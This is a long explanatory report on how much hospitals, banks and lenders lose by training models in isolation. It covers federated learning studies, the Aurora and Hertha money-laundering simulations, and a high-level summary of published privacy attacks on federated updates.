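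The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the old version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the old one. At 60% recall, precision rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at one site.

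All four health systems had tuned the new version to their own patients, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the new definition or model type. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) isolated the effect of tuning better in *Machine Learning Generalizability Across Healthcare Settings*. They found that ready-made models for detecting COVID-19 worked better at other English hospital trusts when retrained partly on local data than when used unchanged or with an adjusted threshold.

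A hospital can therefore improve a shared model using only its own records, if it has enough of them. Sepsis occurred in about 3% of the encounters in the 2026 comparison, so a small hospital with 3,000 encounters a year would have around 100 cases to split between tuning and testing.

### What twenty institutions gained during the pandemic

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) reports the best-known early measurement of the gain from adding hospitals. Twenty institutions on four continents used federated learning to train a model called EXAM on 16,148 real cases. The model used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results from the emergency department to predict how much oxygen support a patient would need 24 and 72 hours later.

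For the 24-hour prediction, models trained at a single site had an average AUC of 0.795 on their own site's test patients and 0.667 across all the sites. EXAM averaged 0.920. The paper reports EXAM's gains as 16% and 38%, but random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the absolute differences of about 0.13 and 0.25 are easier to interpret.

Dayan and colleagues compared EXAM with a neural network trained at each institution alone, which makes its advantage look larger at sites with few cases or few severe ones. One site had only two severe cases in its test data. It would make more sense for a hospital with so little data to use another hospital's model than to train its own. Dayan and colleagues partly tested this, and at the small sites EXAM also beat models trained on larger datasets in the Boston area. They did not compare EXAM with a model trained on pooled records.

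A site's number of cases correlated only moderately with how well its model worked at other sites (0.43 for the 24-hour models and 0.62 for the 72-hour models). The number of cases therefore accounted for about 18% and 38% of the variation. The rest must come from chance and other differences between the sites, such as their mix of patients.

EXAM also did well at three hospitals that were not involved in the training, with an average AUC of 0.944 for the 24-hour prediction. All three were in Massachusetts and shared an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, so they were an easier test than hospitals on another continent would have been. The labels recorded the oxygen patients received, which was not always what they needed. Early in the pandemic, many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, and the model could have learned that habit.

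### Outlining brain tumours at 71 sites

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer that affects about 3 people in 100,000. Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know exactly where the tumour ends. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline the tumour, using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites. They scored it with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two. A perfect match scores 1.

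The baseline was a model trained on public scans of 231 patients. It scored 0.62 for the tumour core, the part that surgeons may remove, and the final model improved on that by 33%. At six sites that took no part in training, the improvement was 27% for the core and 16% for the whole tumour. These gains are large, but they measure the benefit of having about 27 times as much data as a small public collection, not what a major cancer centre would gain over a model of its own.

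In the same study, an intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites was far better than the public one. Adding another 3,843 patients and 36 sites brought no statistically significant improvement. If the error followed the learning curve above, with *b* = 0.3, the first increase in data would halve the error above the floor, and the second would cut the remainder by only a quarter. A test on 154 patients could miss a gain of that size. The intermediate model's errors were also already within the range of disagreement between experts, so there was little left to gain.

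Pati and colleagues also asked the four largest sites, each with more than 200 patients, to improve the public model using only their own scans. Used together, the four resulting models did about as well as the final model, so a few good sites may provide most of the benefit of a very large collaboration. But those sites still had to share their models, and all four started from a public model trained on data from 16 other sites.

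### Which hospitals gain, and which lose

More recent work breaks the average gain down by hospital. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used the records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. For each hospital, it compared a local model with a federated one on the same test patients. The models used 22 routine measurements, such as age, temperature and blood counts.

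The average gain depended on the type of model. AUC rose by about 0.06 for a small neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It rose by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each measurement. Simple models need fewer examples, so a hospital that uses one gains less from other hospitals' data. Some of the gains reported for neural networks may therefore reflect a poor choice of local model.

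The clear gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 in AUC with the random forest, but its test set contained only about 17 people and the confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. At most hospitals, the interval included zero. One hospital's AUC was 0.09 lower with the federated neural network than with its own model, and the interval excluded zero.

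Federated training is only a stand-in for pooling, although *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* cites evidence that the two give comparable results in ideal conditions. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (Hoang, 2025), a master's dissertation, directly compared local, federated and pooled training on brain scans from an Alzheimer's study. The model trained on pooled data from four simulated partners beat each partner's own model, and the best federated method roughly matched it. The test set had only 100 scans, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether the pooled or the federated model is better.

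Stronger evidence on pooling comes from intensive care. *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024) converted four public datasets from Europe and the United States to a common format, giving 334,812 real stays, and trained models to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. A model's AUC sometimes fell by as much as 0.2 when it was applied to a new dataset. Training on several datasets reduced this drop, but the resulting models performed only about as well as the best model trained on a single dataset. Pooling is still useful, because a hospital usually cannot know in advance which single dataset would give it the best model.

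### When the labels disagree

Pooling is most harmful when hospitals use the same label for different things. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two sites were stricter.

Suppose one scan in ten is doubtful, and Hospital A labels all doubtful scans as pneumonia while Hospital B labels none of them that way. A shared model that cannot distinguish the hospitals must treat doubtful scans from both the same way, which adds an average of 5 percentage points of error. The learning curve above implies that pooling would reduce error by only 0.8 points if each hospital has 20,000 cases, and by only 1.9 points if each has 1,000. In either case, the hospitals would have lower average error if they trained separate models.

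A model that can recognise the hospital could learn both definitions, but at a third hospital it would have no basis for choosing between them. It is usually better to agree on the labels before training. Pati and colleagues gave all their sites a written protocol with example images, but one site's outlines were still wrong. That site had only 46 patients, so the errors did little visible damage to the shared model, though similar errors at one of the largest sites could have done much more.

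Pooling can also mislead a model when images of sick and healthy people come from different sources. Early in the pandemic, some researchers built training sets with X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of other people from another. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that models trained this way did very well on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. Any difference between the collections, including the text printed on the images, could serve as a sign of disease in the training data.

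### Do large general models make pooling unnecessary?

A foundation model learns from a very large, broad dataset, and users then adapt it to particular tasks with far fewer examples. In *A Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection from Retinal Images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) trained one on 1.6 million eye images without using any diagnoses. It then needed fewer labelled images than rival models to learn to detect eye diseases. Most of the images came from a single institution, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, so one very large archive can provide some of the benefits of pooling data.

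This kind of training mainly lowers *a* in the learning curve. If it halved *a* to 0.4, a hospital with 1,000 labelled cases would have an error of about 10% instead of 15%. Without the training, the hospital would need about 10,000 labelled cases to reach 10%. Pooling with nineteen similar hospitals would then cut the error by only 3 percentage points instead of 6.

A narrow range of sources is harder to overcome. *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten publicly available models that analyse microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Only one encoded the tissue's biology more strongly than the centre, and only slightly. When the models misclassified a cancer, they tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same centre. Some of these models were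 trained on far more images than Zech and colleagues had, yet they were open to the same kind of shortcut.

General language models learn much of their medicine from published text, so they can learn the signs of sepsis without hospital records. *Large Language Models Are Less Effective at Clinical Prediction Tasks than Locally Trained Machine Learning Models* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that conventional models trained on hospital records made much better predictions than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those two models are now several generations old, so the result is little evidence about the models of late 2026. But even a much better model cannot learn from published text how often patients at a particular hospital develop sepsis, or which of that hospital's machines serves the sickest ward.

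A language model could help hospitals pool data by applying one definition of pneumonia to all their reports. The models trained on Epic's Cosmos collection are broad because they learned from many hospitals' records, so their success is evidence for pooling rather than evidence that models can do without it.

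## What does isolation cost fraud, money-laundering and credit models?

A large bank may hold years of records on millions of customers and still miss a crime because other banks hold the records of the other payments involved. It rarely has too few payments to train a model, whereas a hospital working alone may have too few patients.

A bank that holds a fifth of a country's accounts sees a payment if it holds the account at either end, which happens 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). If money passes through four accounts in three payments, the bank sees all three payments only about 10% of the time. To do so, it must hold either the second account and at least one of the last two (0.2 × 0.36), or the first and third but not the second (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2). Another ten years of the bank's own records would not raise that figure. The calculation assumes that launderers pick banks at random. If they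 use a different bank for each account, no bank sees all three payments.

Isolated banks can lack examples of fraud as well as links between payments. A new kind of scam may hit one bank for months before it reaches another, and a model trained at the second bank will not have learned to recognise it. A model trained elsewhere could help the second bank detect the scam, but it would not give the bank access to payment records held by others.

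### Project Aurora's four ways of sharing

The best-known attempt to measure how much isolation weakens these models is the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023). It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, and planted two kinds of laundering in the data. In layering, money moves from one account through a growing number of others, then collects in a single account, and mules keep a small cut at each step. In smurfing, criminals keep each payment below a reporting threshold.

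The researchers then compared isolated banks with four sharing arrangements. In the first two, institutions pooled their payment data, either within each country or across all six. In the third, a hybrid, each country pooled its own data and the countries trained a model together by federated learning. In the fourth, which was fully federated, institutions trained a model by federated learning without pooling any data.

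| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated banks using fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| National pools | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Cross-border pool | About 75% | 80% |
| Hybrid | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Fully federated | Slightly below the hybrid | 40% |

The cross-border pool found three times as many launderers as the isolated banks. But the isolated banks used fixed rules, such as flagging any cash deposit above a set amount, while the pools used machine learning. A bank could get part of that gain by buying a better model, without sharing data.

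Another experiment in the same project makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of machine learning from that of sharing data. Isolated banks that switched from rules to machine learning found more than twice as many launderers, so over 50% if the rules found 25%. The best model with a cross-border view found about 80%. Machine learning therefore accounted for at least 25 of the 55 percentage points gained, and seeing more payments for at most 30. For every 100 false alarms that the isolated rules raised, isolated machine learning raised about 60 and a national view about 25, so sharing removed more than half of the false alarms that remained after the switch to machine learning.

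Pooling payments mainly helped the graph neural network, which takes the network of accounts and payments as its input. Logistic regression improved only slightly. The researchers had not tuned any of the models, and a tuned logistic regression might have gained more. Even so, a bank would probably gain little from pooled payments if its model cannot follow money from account to account.

Federated training alone did much worse. It cut false alarms by 40%, the same as isolated machine learning. Its recall is less clear, because the BIS Innovation Hub places it slightly below the hybrid's 70% but also calls it twice that of isolated rules, which would be about 50%. If the lower figure is right, federated training found no more launderers than isolated models did. That would make sense, because each bank gets a model trained on every bank's cases but applies it only to its own payments. In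 the hybrid, federated learning connected countries whose banks had already pooled their payments, so the model could use far more of the network.

### Project Hertha's smaller gain

Project Hertha, published by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England in June 2025, tested isolated banks more fairly. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, and planted 2,000 laundering schemes that followed ten patterns. It used the same type of model, which combines many small decision trees, for the banks and for the operator of the payment system.

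Each bank had full records of its own customers, including their cash and card transactions. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each party, but it had these for every bank. In the combined arrangement, each bank fed the operator's risk scores into its own model.

The researchers trained the models on seven of the ten patterns, using data from the first nine months, and tested them on the last three months. They kept the other three patterns out of training to imitate new kinds of crime. The table shows the share of illicit accounts found under each arrangement.

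| Crime patterns | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven used in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Three kept back | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Sharing raised recall by five percentage points overall and by eight for the new patterns. The project's headline figures of 12% and 26% are the same gains in relative terms.

The scores helped most with schemes that involved many accounts within the payment system, such as one account paying many others or collecting from them. The scores doubled the accuracy of detection for some of these schemes. They helped much less when criminals used few accounts or switched between cash and bank transfers, because the operator did not see the cash.

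### How many of the flagged customers are innocent?

In Hertha, 1% of accounts were illicit, and every model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. A group of 100,000 accounts would therefore have 1,000 illicit accounts and 1,000 flagged ones. If 440 of the flagged accounts are illicit, recall and precision are both 44%, and the other 560 flagged accounts belong to innocent customers. With the operator's scores, the banks would find 490 illicit accounts and flag 510 innocent ones. This is a useful improvement, but more than half of the alerts would still be wrong.

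Recall and precision match only because the two shares are equal. In general:

precision = recall × (share of accounts that are illicit / share of accounts flagged)

If crime is rarer, a larger share of the same model's alerts are false. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 accounts are criminal, and the model still catches 44% of criminals and wrongly flags 0.57% of honest customers. It would raise 44 correct alerts and about 565 false ones, so 93% of its alerts would be wrong. The BIS Innovation Hub chose a criminal share of 1% based on expert advice and existing statistics, but nobody knows the true share because most laundering goes undetected. The Hub also cites reports that up to 95% of alerts at many banks are false.

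A stricter threshold reduces the harm to innocent customers. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the criminals, 73% of them were innocent. A regulator comparing two schemes would need to hold the number of alerts constant, as Hertha did, or one scheme could look better just because it flagged more accounts.

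### Labels matter more than links

Hertha's gain depended on how the banks used the operator's scores. Banks that relied on those scores alone did worse than banks that ignored them. Banks did best when their own models learned from past investigations which of the operator's warnings were reliable. Banks would therefore have to record the outcome of each investigation and tell the operator.

The researchers also tried models that had no labelled cases and simply looked for unusual accounts. The payment system's recall fell from 39% to 6%, a drop of 33 percentage points, while sharing raised the banks' recall by only five points. This is a problem for anti-money-laundering work, where secrecy rules make it hard for banks to pool their labels. A model trained on every bank's payments but no confirmed cases could do worse than one trained by a single bank with good records of its own investigations.

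A better model can also help as much as more data. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds, with 1 being a perfect score. Access to the operator's scores raised the banks' average precision from 0.44 to 0.50. Replacing the decision trees with a deep-learning model raised the operator's average precision by the same amount, from 0.40 to 0.46, without any new data.

### Why the two projects disagree

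The fixed-rule baseline explains only part of the difference between Aurora and Hertha. Even compared with machine learning on isolated data, Aurora's cross-border view detected up to 60% more launderers (80% against just over 50%), while Hertha's banks found 12% more.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what the banks shared. Aurora gave one model the whole network of payments, while Hertha's banks received only a score for each account from an operator that knew little about the customers. Hertha's banks also had rich data of their own, so the scores had less to add.

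The simulated crimes also differed. Aurora's researchers chose complex schemes that they considered "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project" and spread them over 29 institutions. Hertha's ten patterns included one with no network of accounts. Hertha also had only eight banks, so more of each scheme would stay inside a single bank. If customers were spread evenly and paid one another at random, one payment in eight would stay within one bank in Hertha, compared with one in 29 in Aurora.

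Hertha therefore better indicates how much a bank that already has a decent model would gain from a payment system's warnings. Aurora comes closer to showing the most that a complete data pool could achieve against criminals who use many banks.

Neither simulation can show how much real crime pooling data would catch, because the researchers wrote the criminals' behaviour. A model trained on such data learns the designers' idea of laundering. Hertha's three unseen patterns are only a partial check, because the same team designed all ten patterns. The researchers also know every guilty account in a simulation, whereas real banks label undetected launderers as honest. These wrong labels distort training and make the model's true recall impossible to calculate.

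Aurora's researchers assumed that laundering patterns would stay the same over time, but real launderers who knew of a joint monitoring scheme could switch to cash, cryptocurrency or banks outside it, which would reduce the gain. But launderers who already spread their accounts across banks to avoid detection would be more exposed to joint monitoring than the simulated launderers, whose accounts are spread by chance.

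*Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how fraudsters in Britain move to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker checks when one bank tightens its own. Some of the fraud that a bank prevents with a better model may therefore reappear elsewhere. An experiment that counts only the first bank's savings would exaggerate the benefit to the public and could miss the losses at weaker firms.

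### What a bank can work out from its own records

An isolated bank can still see some suspicious activity in accounts at other banks. Suppose twelve unconnected customers of Bank A all pay the same account at Bank B in one morning. Bank A does not hold that account, but its own records show the suspicious pattern of payments into it.

Losavio and colleagues tested how much silos gain from using their own records of payments to and from outside accounts. They split a simulated payment network among 4 to 32 silos, which trained a shared model by federated learning. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). When the silos discarded all payments to and from outside accounts, F1 fell close to zero as the number of silos grew. When each silo instead used its records of those payments to estimate the outside accounts' activity, F1 rose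 by a median of 0.275 with four silos. Splitting the network further, into 32 silos, cut F1 by only 0.008 for one model and 0.028 for another, although each silo then had records of much less of the outside accounts' activity.

The silos then also shared how many payments each outside account had received and how many it had sent. With these counts, the federated model often matched or beat a model trained on the full pooled network. Sharing detailed summaries of each account, computed by the bank that held it, helped only in some cases.

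How much a bank needs to share depends on the crime. In a separate simulation, a bank could see a tenth of each outside account's activity. For crimes in which many accounts pay into one, simple counts provided about three-quarters of the benefit of a detailed summary, because the number of payments revealed the crime. The counts were almost useless for detecting money that travels in a circle, because the bank had to identify the one payment that closed the circle and could not infer an unseen payment from a total.

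These results weaken any study that deletes cross-bank payments from the isolated banks' data and then reports a large gain from restoring them, because real banks already hold their own side of those payments. But the silos still trained a model together, so the results do not show that a bank can manage without any cooperation. The network and the divisions between banks were also artificial.

### Learning about frauds that other banks have seen

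Card and transfer fraud often leaves traces within a single payment, such as an unusual location or a very new account, so a bank can benefit from other banks' examples of fraud without seeing their payments. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, with researchers from J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York, Royal Bank of Canada and NVIDIA, which makes the software they used.

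In one study, five artificial banks each had 200,000 payments, 0.5% to 0.6% of them fraudulent. Models trained on a single bank's data had an average F1 of 0.643. Federated training raised F1 to 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on pooled data.

The size of this gain is largely due to the experiment's design. The researchers gave each bank a different selection of fraud types, then tested every model on all the types. A local model that scored 0.9 on the half of the types it had seen and 0.4 on the other half would average 0.65, even though it was good at detecting the fraud its own bank faced. The federated model did learn to recognise types that a bank had never seen, with an F1 above 0.94 on some of them. That is valuable if frauds arrive at different banks at different times, but the gain will be smaller if all the banks face much the same frauds.

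The researchers defined the frauds by rules, such as a particular combination of account age and amount, which a neural network can learn fairly easily. Roth and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with making the banks equal in size and assuming that they all behave honestly.

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, ran a larger trial of federated learning with 13 of them (Swift, 2025). The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement did not give recall or precision, so the share of known frauds caught could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The ten million transactions in the trial were all artificial, and Swift planned to use real ones in a second phase.

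### A British pilot with real payments

Pay.UK, the non-profit company that runs Britain's main retail payment systems, pooled real payment records from several banks under a data-sharing agreement. It gave the records to three companies, Visa, Featurespace and Synectics, which each built their own models and checked them against known frauds.

*Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations* (May 2024) reported an average "uplift" of 40% in fraud detection, with five false alarms for every fraud found, a precision of about 17%. Pay.UK estimated that the service would detect more than £112 million of fraud a year.

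Electronic Payments International makes the meaning of "uplift" clearer by reporting that Featurespace found 43% of the fraud that the existing systems had missed, worth £138.7 million. If the banks already stop 60 of every 100 frauds, finding 40% of the other 40 would add 16 and raise overall recall from 60% to 76%. At five false alarms for each additional fraud found, those 16 would come with 80 wrongly flagged payments.

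The published figures do not fully agree. If £112 million is 40% of the missed fraud, the total missed was £280 million, but Featurespace's figures imply about £320 million. Visa said it had identified 54% of the fraudulent transactions that the banks' checks had missed, and put the potential saving at £330 million. The companies may have counted different payments, or the number of frauds instead of their value. All three were testing products they hoped to sell.

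The pilot is still important evidence, because the fraud was real and the banks' own systems had failed to stop it. It shows that a new model trained on several banks' payments can find fraud that those systems miss, but not how much of the improvement came from pooling the payments. To measure that, each company would also have had to train its model on one bank's payments and report the difference. Synectics also added data from loan and account applications and from a shared fraud database, which makes the effect of pooling even harder to isolate. The tests used past payments, so the fraudsters had no opportunity to adapt.

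Pay.UK has since been developing a way for the sending and receiving banks to exchange risk information before a payment goes through, according to *Fraud at the Fraud Leaders' Summit*. In the earlier example, where Bank A's customer thought she was paying her builder, this could have helped Bank A because Bank B might already have had doubts about the account. Banks can exchange this information without sharing a model or pooling everyone's payments.

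Money-laundering models are harder to test on real data because there are fewer confirmed cases to check them against. The second phase of the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, announced in July 2025, is meant to produce real-world trials. Singapore's trial with five banks may also provide evidence.

### Credit models

A lender needs to know what an applicant owes elsewhere, but it does not need to trace a network of payments, because repayment depends mostly on the applicant's own circumstances. Suppose an applicant earns £3,000 a month and pays £200 of it to Lender A and a total of £1,100 to four other lenders. From its own records, Lender A would calculate that debt takes 7% of the applicant's income, when the true figure is 43%. Adding records of a million other borrowers would not show Lender A the missing £1,100.

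Credit bureaus already supply much of this information, so by not pooling data, a lender that uses one loses only what the bureau leaves out. Experiments with federated learning usually measure how much a lender gains from training on more borrowers, rather than the value of that missing information.

Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni (2025), in *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security*, describe one such experiment with real mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys home loans from lenders. They divided the loans among 14 simulated lenders and predicted which borrowers would default. Accuracy rose from 95.04% for models trained by single lenders to 99.04% with federated training, and F1 rose from 92.65% to 98.22%. Lenders with few loans benefited from larger lenders' data, but the federated model did well even without the largest contributors.

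Real lenders would probably not gain as much. The loans date from the mortgage crisis of 2006–2009, and Kennedy and colleagues regard the near-perfect scores as an optimistic upper bound. All the loans also met one buyer's requirements, so the simulated lenders probably had more in common than real ones do. The federated model also beat a model trained on all the loans together, which is strange because both had access to the same information. The pooled model may have been poorly tuned, in which case the single lenders' models may have been too.

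The survey also covers a federated system for predicting loan approvals, whose accuracy rose from 84% to 92% over successive rounds of training. That increase doesn't show how well a lender would have done alone. The firmer evidence on credit comes from real lenders that exchanged information about the same borrowers, such as those covered by the nationwide disclosure rule described earlier.

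## Can models learn across organisations without moving the records?

The brain-tumour project at 71 sites and the pandemic project at 20 institutions both used federated learning, in which partners exchange a model's parameters instead of their records.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. A coordinator, usually a server run by one partner or a software company, sends every organisation the same starting model. Each organisation trains its copy on its own records and returns the changed parameters. The coordinator averages them to produce the next starting model, and the partners repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

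The average gives more weight to organisations with more records:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the value that organisation *k* returns for a parameter, *n*ₖ is its number of records and *n* is the total. Suppose hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new value is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44

An unweighted average would be 0.37. Weighting each hospital by its number of patients gives every patient equal influence, but it gives the largest hospital 60% of the total weight. The coordinator calculates the weighted average the same way for every other parameter, and there may be millions.

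If each hospital took one small training step per round, using all its records, the average of those steps would equal the step a model would take if trained on the pooled records. Training that way could require many thousands of rounds. Federated averaging reduces communication by letting each hospital take many steps before it reports back, but the extra steps can make the result differ from that of pooled training.

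### When the sites' data differ

Suppose two hospitals of equal size train a model with a single parameter, *w*. Hospital A's error is 10*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0. Hospital B's error is (*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1. The best shared value is 1/11, or about 0.09, because Hospital A's error rises faster as *w* moves away from its best value. But if each hospital trains until its own error is as low as possible, A returns 0 and B returns 1, and the average is 0.5. The total error at 0.5 is 2.75, about three times the 0.91 at the best shared value. More rounds would not help, because each hospital would return the same number every time.

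Researchers call this client drift. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested an extreme case in which each participant had examples of only one category. Accuracy fell by up to 55%. Giving every participant the same set of examples, equal to 5% of the data, recovered much of the lost accuracy. Hospitals could use public scans for this, but not records they cannot share.

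The simplest remedy is to average more often. Another is FedProx, a variant of federated averaging from *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018), which adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model:

(μ / 2) · (*w* − *w*ₜ)²

Here *w*ₜ is the value at the start of the round and μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 20, the two hospitals in the example would settle at about 0.15, much closer to the best value of 0.09. The penalty also slows training, because each round moves the model less. FedProx was the method that roughly matched pooled training in Hoang's experiments on Alzheimer's scans.

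*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how each site's update direction differs from the average and subtracts the difference, which roughly doubles the data sent. Sites can also keep part of the model local, such as the layers that adjust for a scanner's brightness, or adapt the finished model to their own patients. None of these methods helps much if two hospitals would label the same scan differently.

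### Matching customers without exchanging lists

In a vertical split, as with the bank and the telephone company earlier, the partners must find the customers they share before they can train a model.

Exchanging hashed telephone numbers would be a poor way to do this. A hash function turns each number into a code that is hard to reverse directly, but there are only a billion possible British mobile numbers, so a company could hash them all within minutes and look up every code it received.

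Private set intersection avoids this problem by using two secret keys, one for each company. Each company converts its customers' identifiers to large numbers, raises them to the power of its key and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. It sends the results to the other company, which repeats the calculation on them with its own key. The result is the same whichever key is applied first, so a shared customer ends up with the same code on both lists.

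In a small example, the customer is 5, the prime is 23, and the secret powers are 6 for the bank and 15 for the telephone company. The bank turns 5 into 8, and the telephone company turns 8 into 2. If the telephone company goes first, it turns 5 into 19, and the bank turns 19 into 2. Because both results are 2, the companies can tell that they share this customer. With realistically large numbers, neither could identify the customers that only the other has.

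At least one company still learns which customers the companies have in common. More elaborate protocols keep the matches encrypted but need more computing resources. The basic method requires identifiers to match exactly, so it can miss a customer whose name is misspelt.

During training, each company computes part of a score from its own fields. Suppose the bank's part for one borrower is 1.2 and the telephone company's is −0.4. The total is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance of default under the usual logistic formula. The bank knows whether the borrower defaulted, so it can calculate the error, which both companies need to adjust their parameters.

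Sending that error openly would reveal the outcome. The error is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31 if the borrower defaulted and 0.69 if not, so a negative error always means a default. Encryption can hide the errors, but Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* that a participant could often infer the labels from its own part of the trained model. Vertical partners also depend on each other after training, because the model needs both sets of fields to assess a new applicant.

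### What an update can reveal

In ordinary horizontal federated learning, the coordinator can work out an organisation's update by subtracting the parameters it sent from those it got back. In simple models, that update can contain a patient's data almost verbatim.

In a model with one weight for age, one for blood pressure and a constant, a training step on one patient's record changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the patient's value, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone. If the patient is 54 with a blood pressure of 130 and the error is 0.3, the three changes are proportional to 16.2, 39 and 0.3. Dividing the first two by the third gives the patient's age and blood pressure, 54 and 130.

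Adding a second patient makes this harder. If that patient is 70 and the error is 0.1, the combined changes for age and the constant are 23.2 and 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives 58, which is neither patient's age. But larger models give an attacker many more numbers to work with. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered recognisable images by searching for inputs that would produce the observed update.

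Many of these attacks rely on conditions that hospitals can avoid. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2023) examined medical images and found that earlier attacks were impractical when sites updated certain statistics inside the model during training, as they normally would. The researchers then built an attack that worked despite these updates, so normal training does not guarantee protection. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading attacks in more realistic conditions and called them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

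Tables like those that banks and insurers hold may be more exposed than images. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on four public datasets, including credit and health-insurance records. The attack recovered large parts of the data with over 90% accuracy, even from updates that combined 128 records. It would be harder to use against a bank that trains on millions of records in many steps, but not against a clinic with 100 patients.

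These attacks assume that the coordinator follows the rules and only studies what it receives. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest coordinator can make small changes to the model so that updates contain exact copies of training records, even from large batches. Partners can guard against this by inspecting the model before they run it.

An attacker may not need to reconstruct a record to learn something private about a person. A membership inference attack determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and if all the partners are HIV clinics, that alone reveals the diagnosis.

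Wholesale reconstruction of patient files looks unlikely in a federation of large hospitals with a trustworthy coordinator. The EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' privacy supervisor, similarly found in a report with Spain's regulator that reconstruction is complicated and works for only a fraction of the training data. The danger is greater for small sites and unusual patients. Attacks also improve, and the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) warn that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people.

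### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the average without seeing any hospital's update. In the earlier example, the three hospitals' weighted values are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own.

| Hospital | True value | Mask shared with the first partner | Mask shared with the second partner | Value sent |
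|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | +5 (with B) | +2 (with C) | 7.02 |
| B | 0.12 | −5 (with A) | +7 (with C) | 2.12 |
| C | 0.30 | −2 (with A) | −7 (with B) | −8.70 |

The values sent add up to 0.44 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so nobody can learn anything from a masked value on its own.

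If Hospital C's connection fails after the others have sent their values, its masks no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that solves this by giving participants pieces of one another's secrets. If enough participants combine their pieces, they can remove the leftover masks. With 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, the protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as ordinary averaging, which hospitals with good connections could easily handle.

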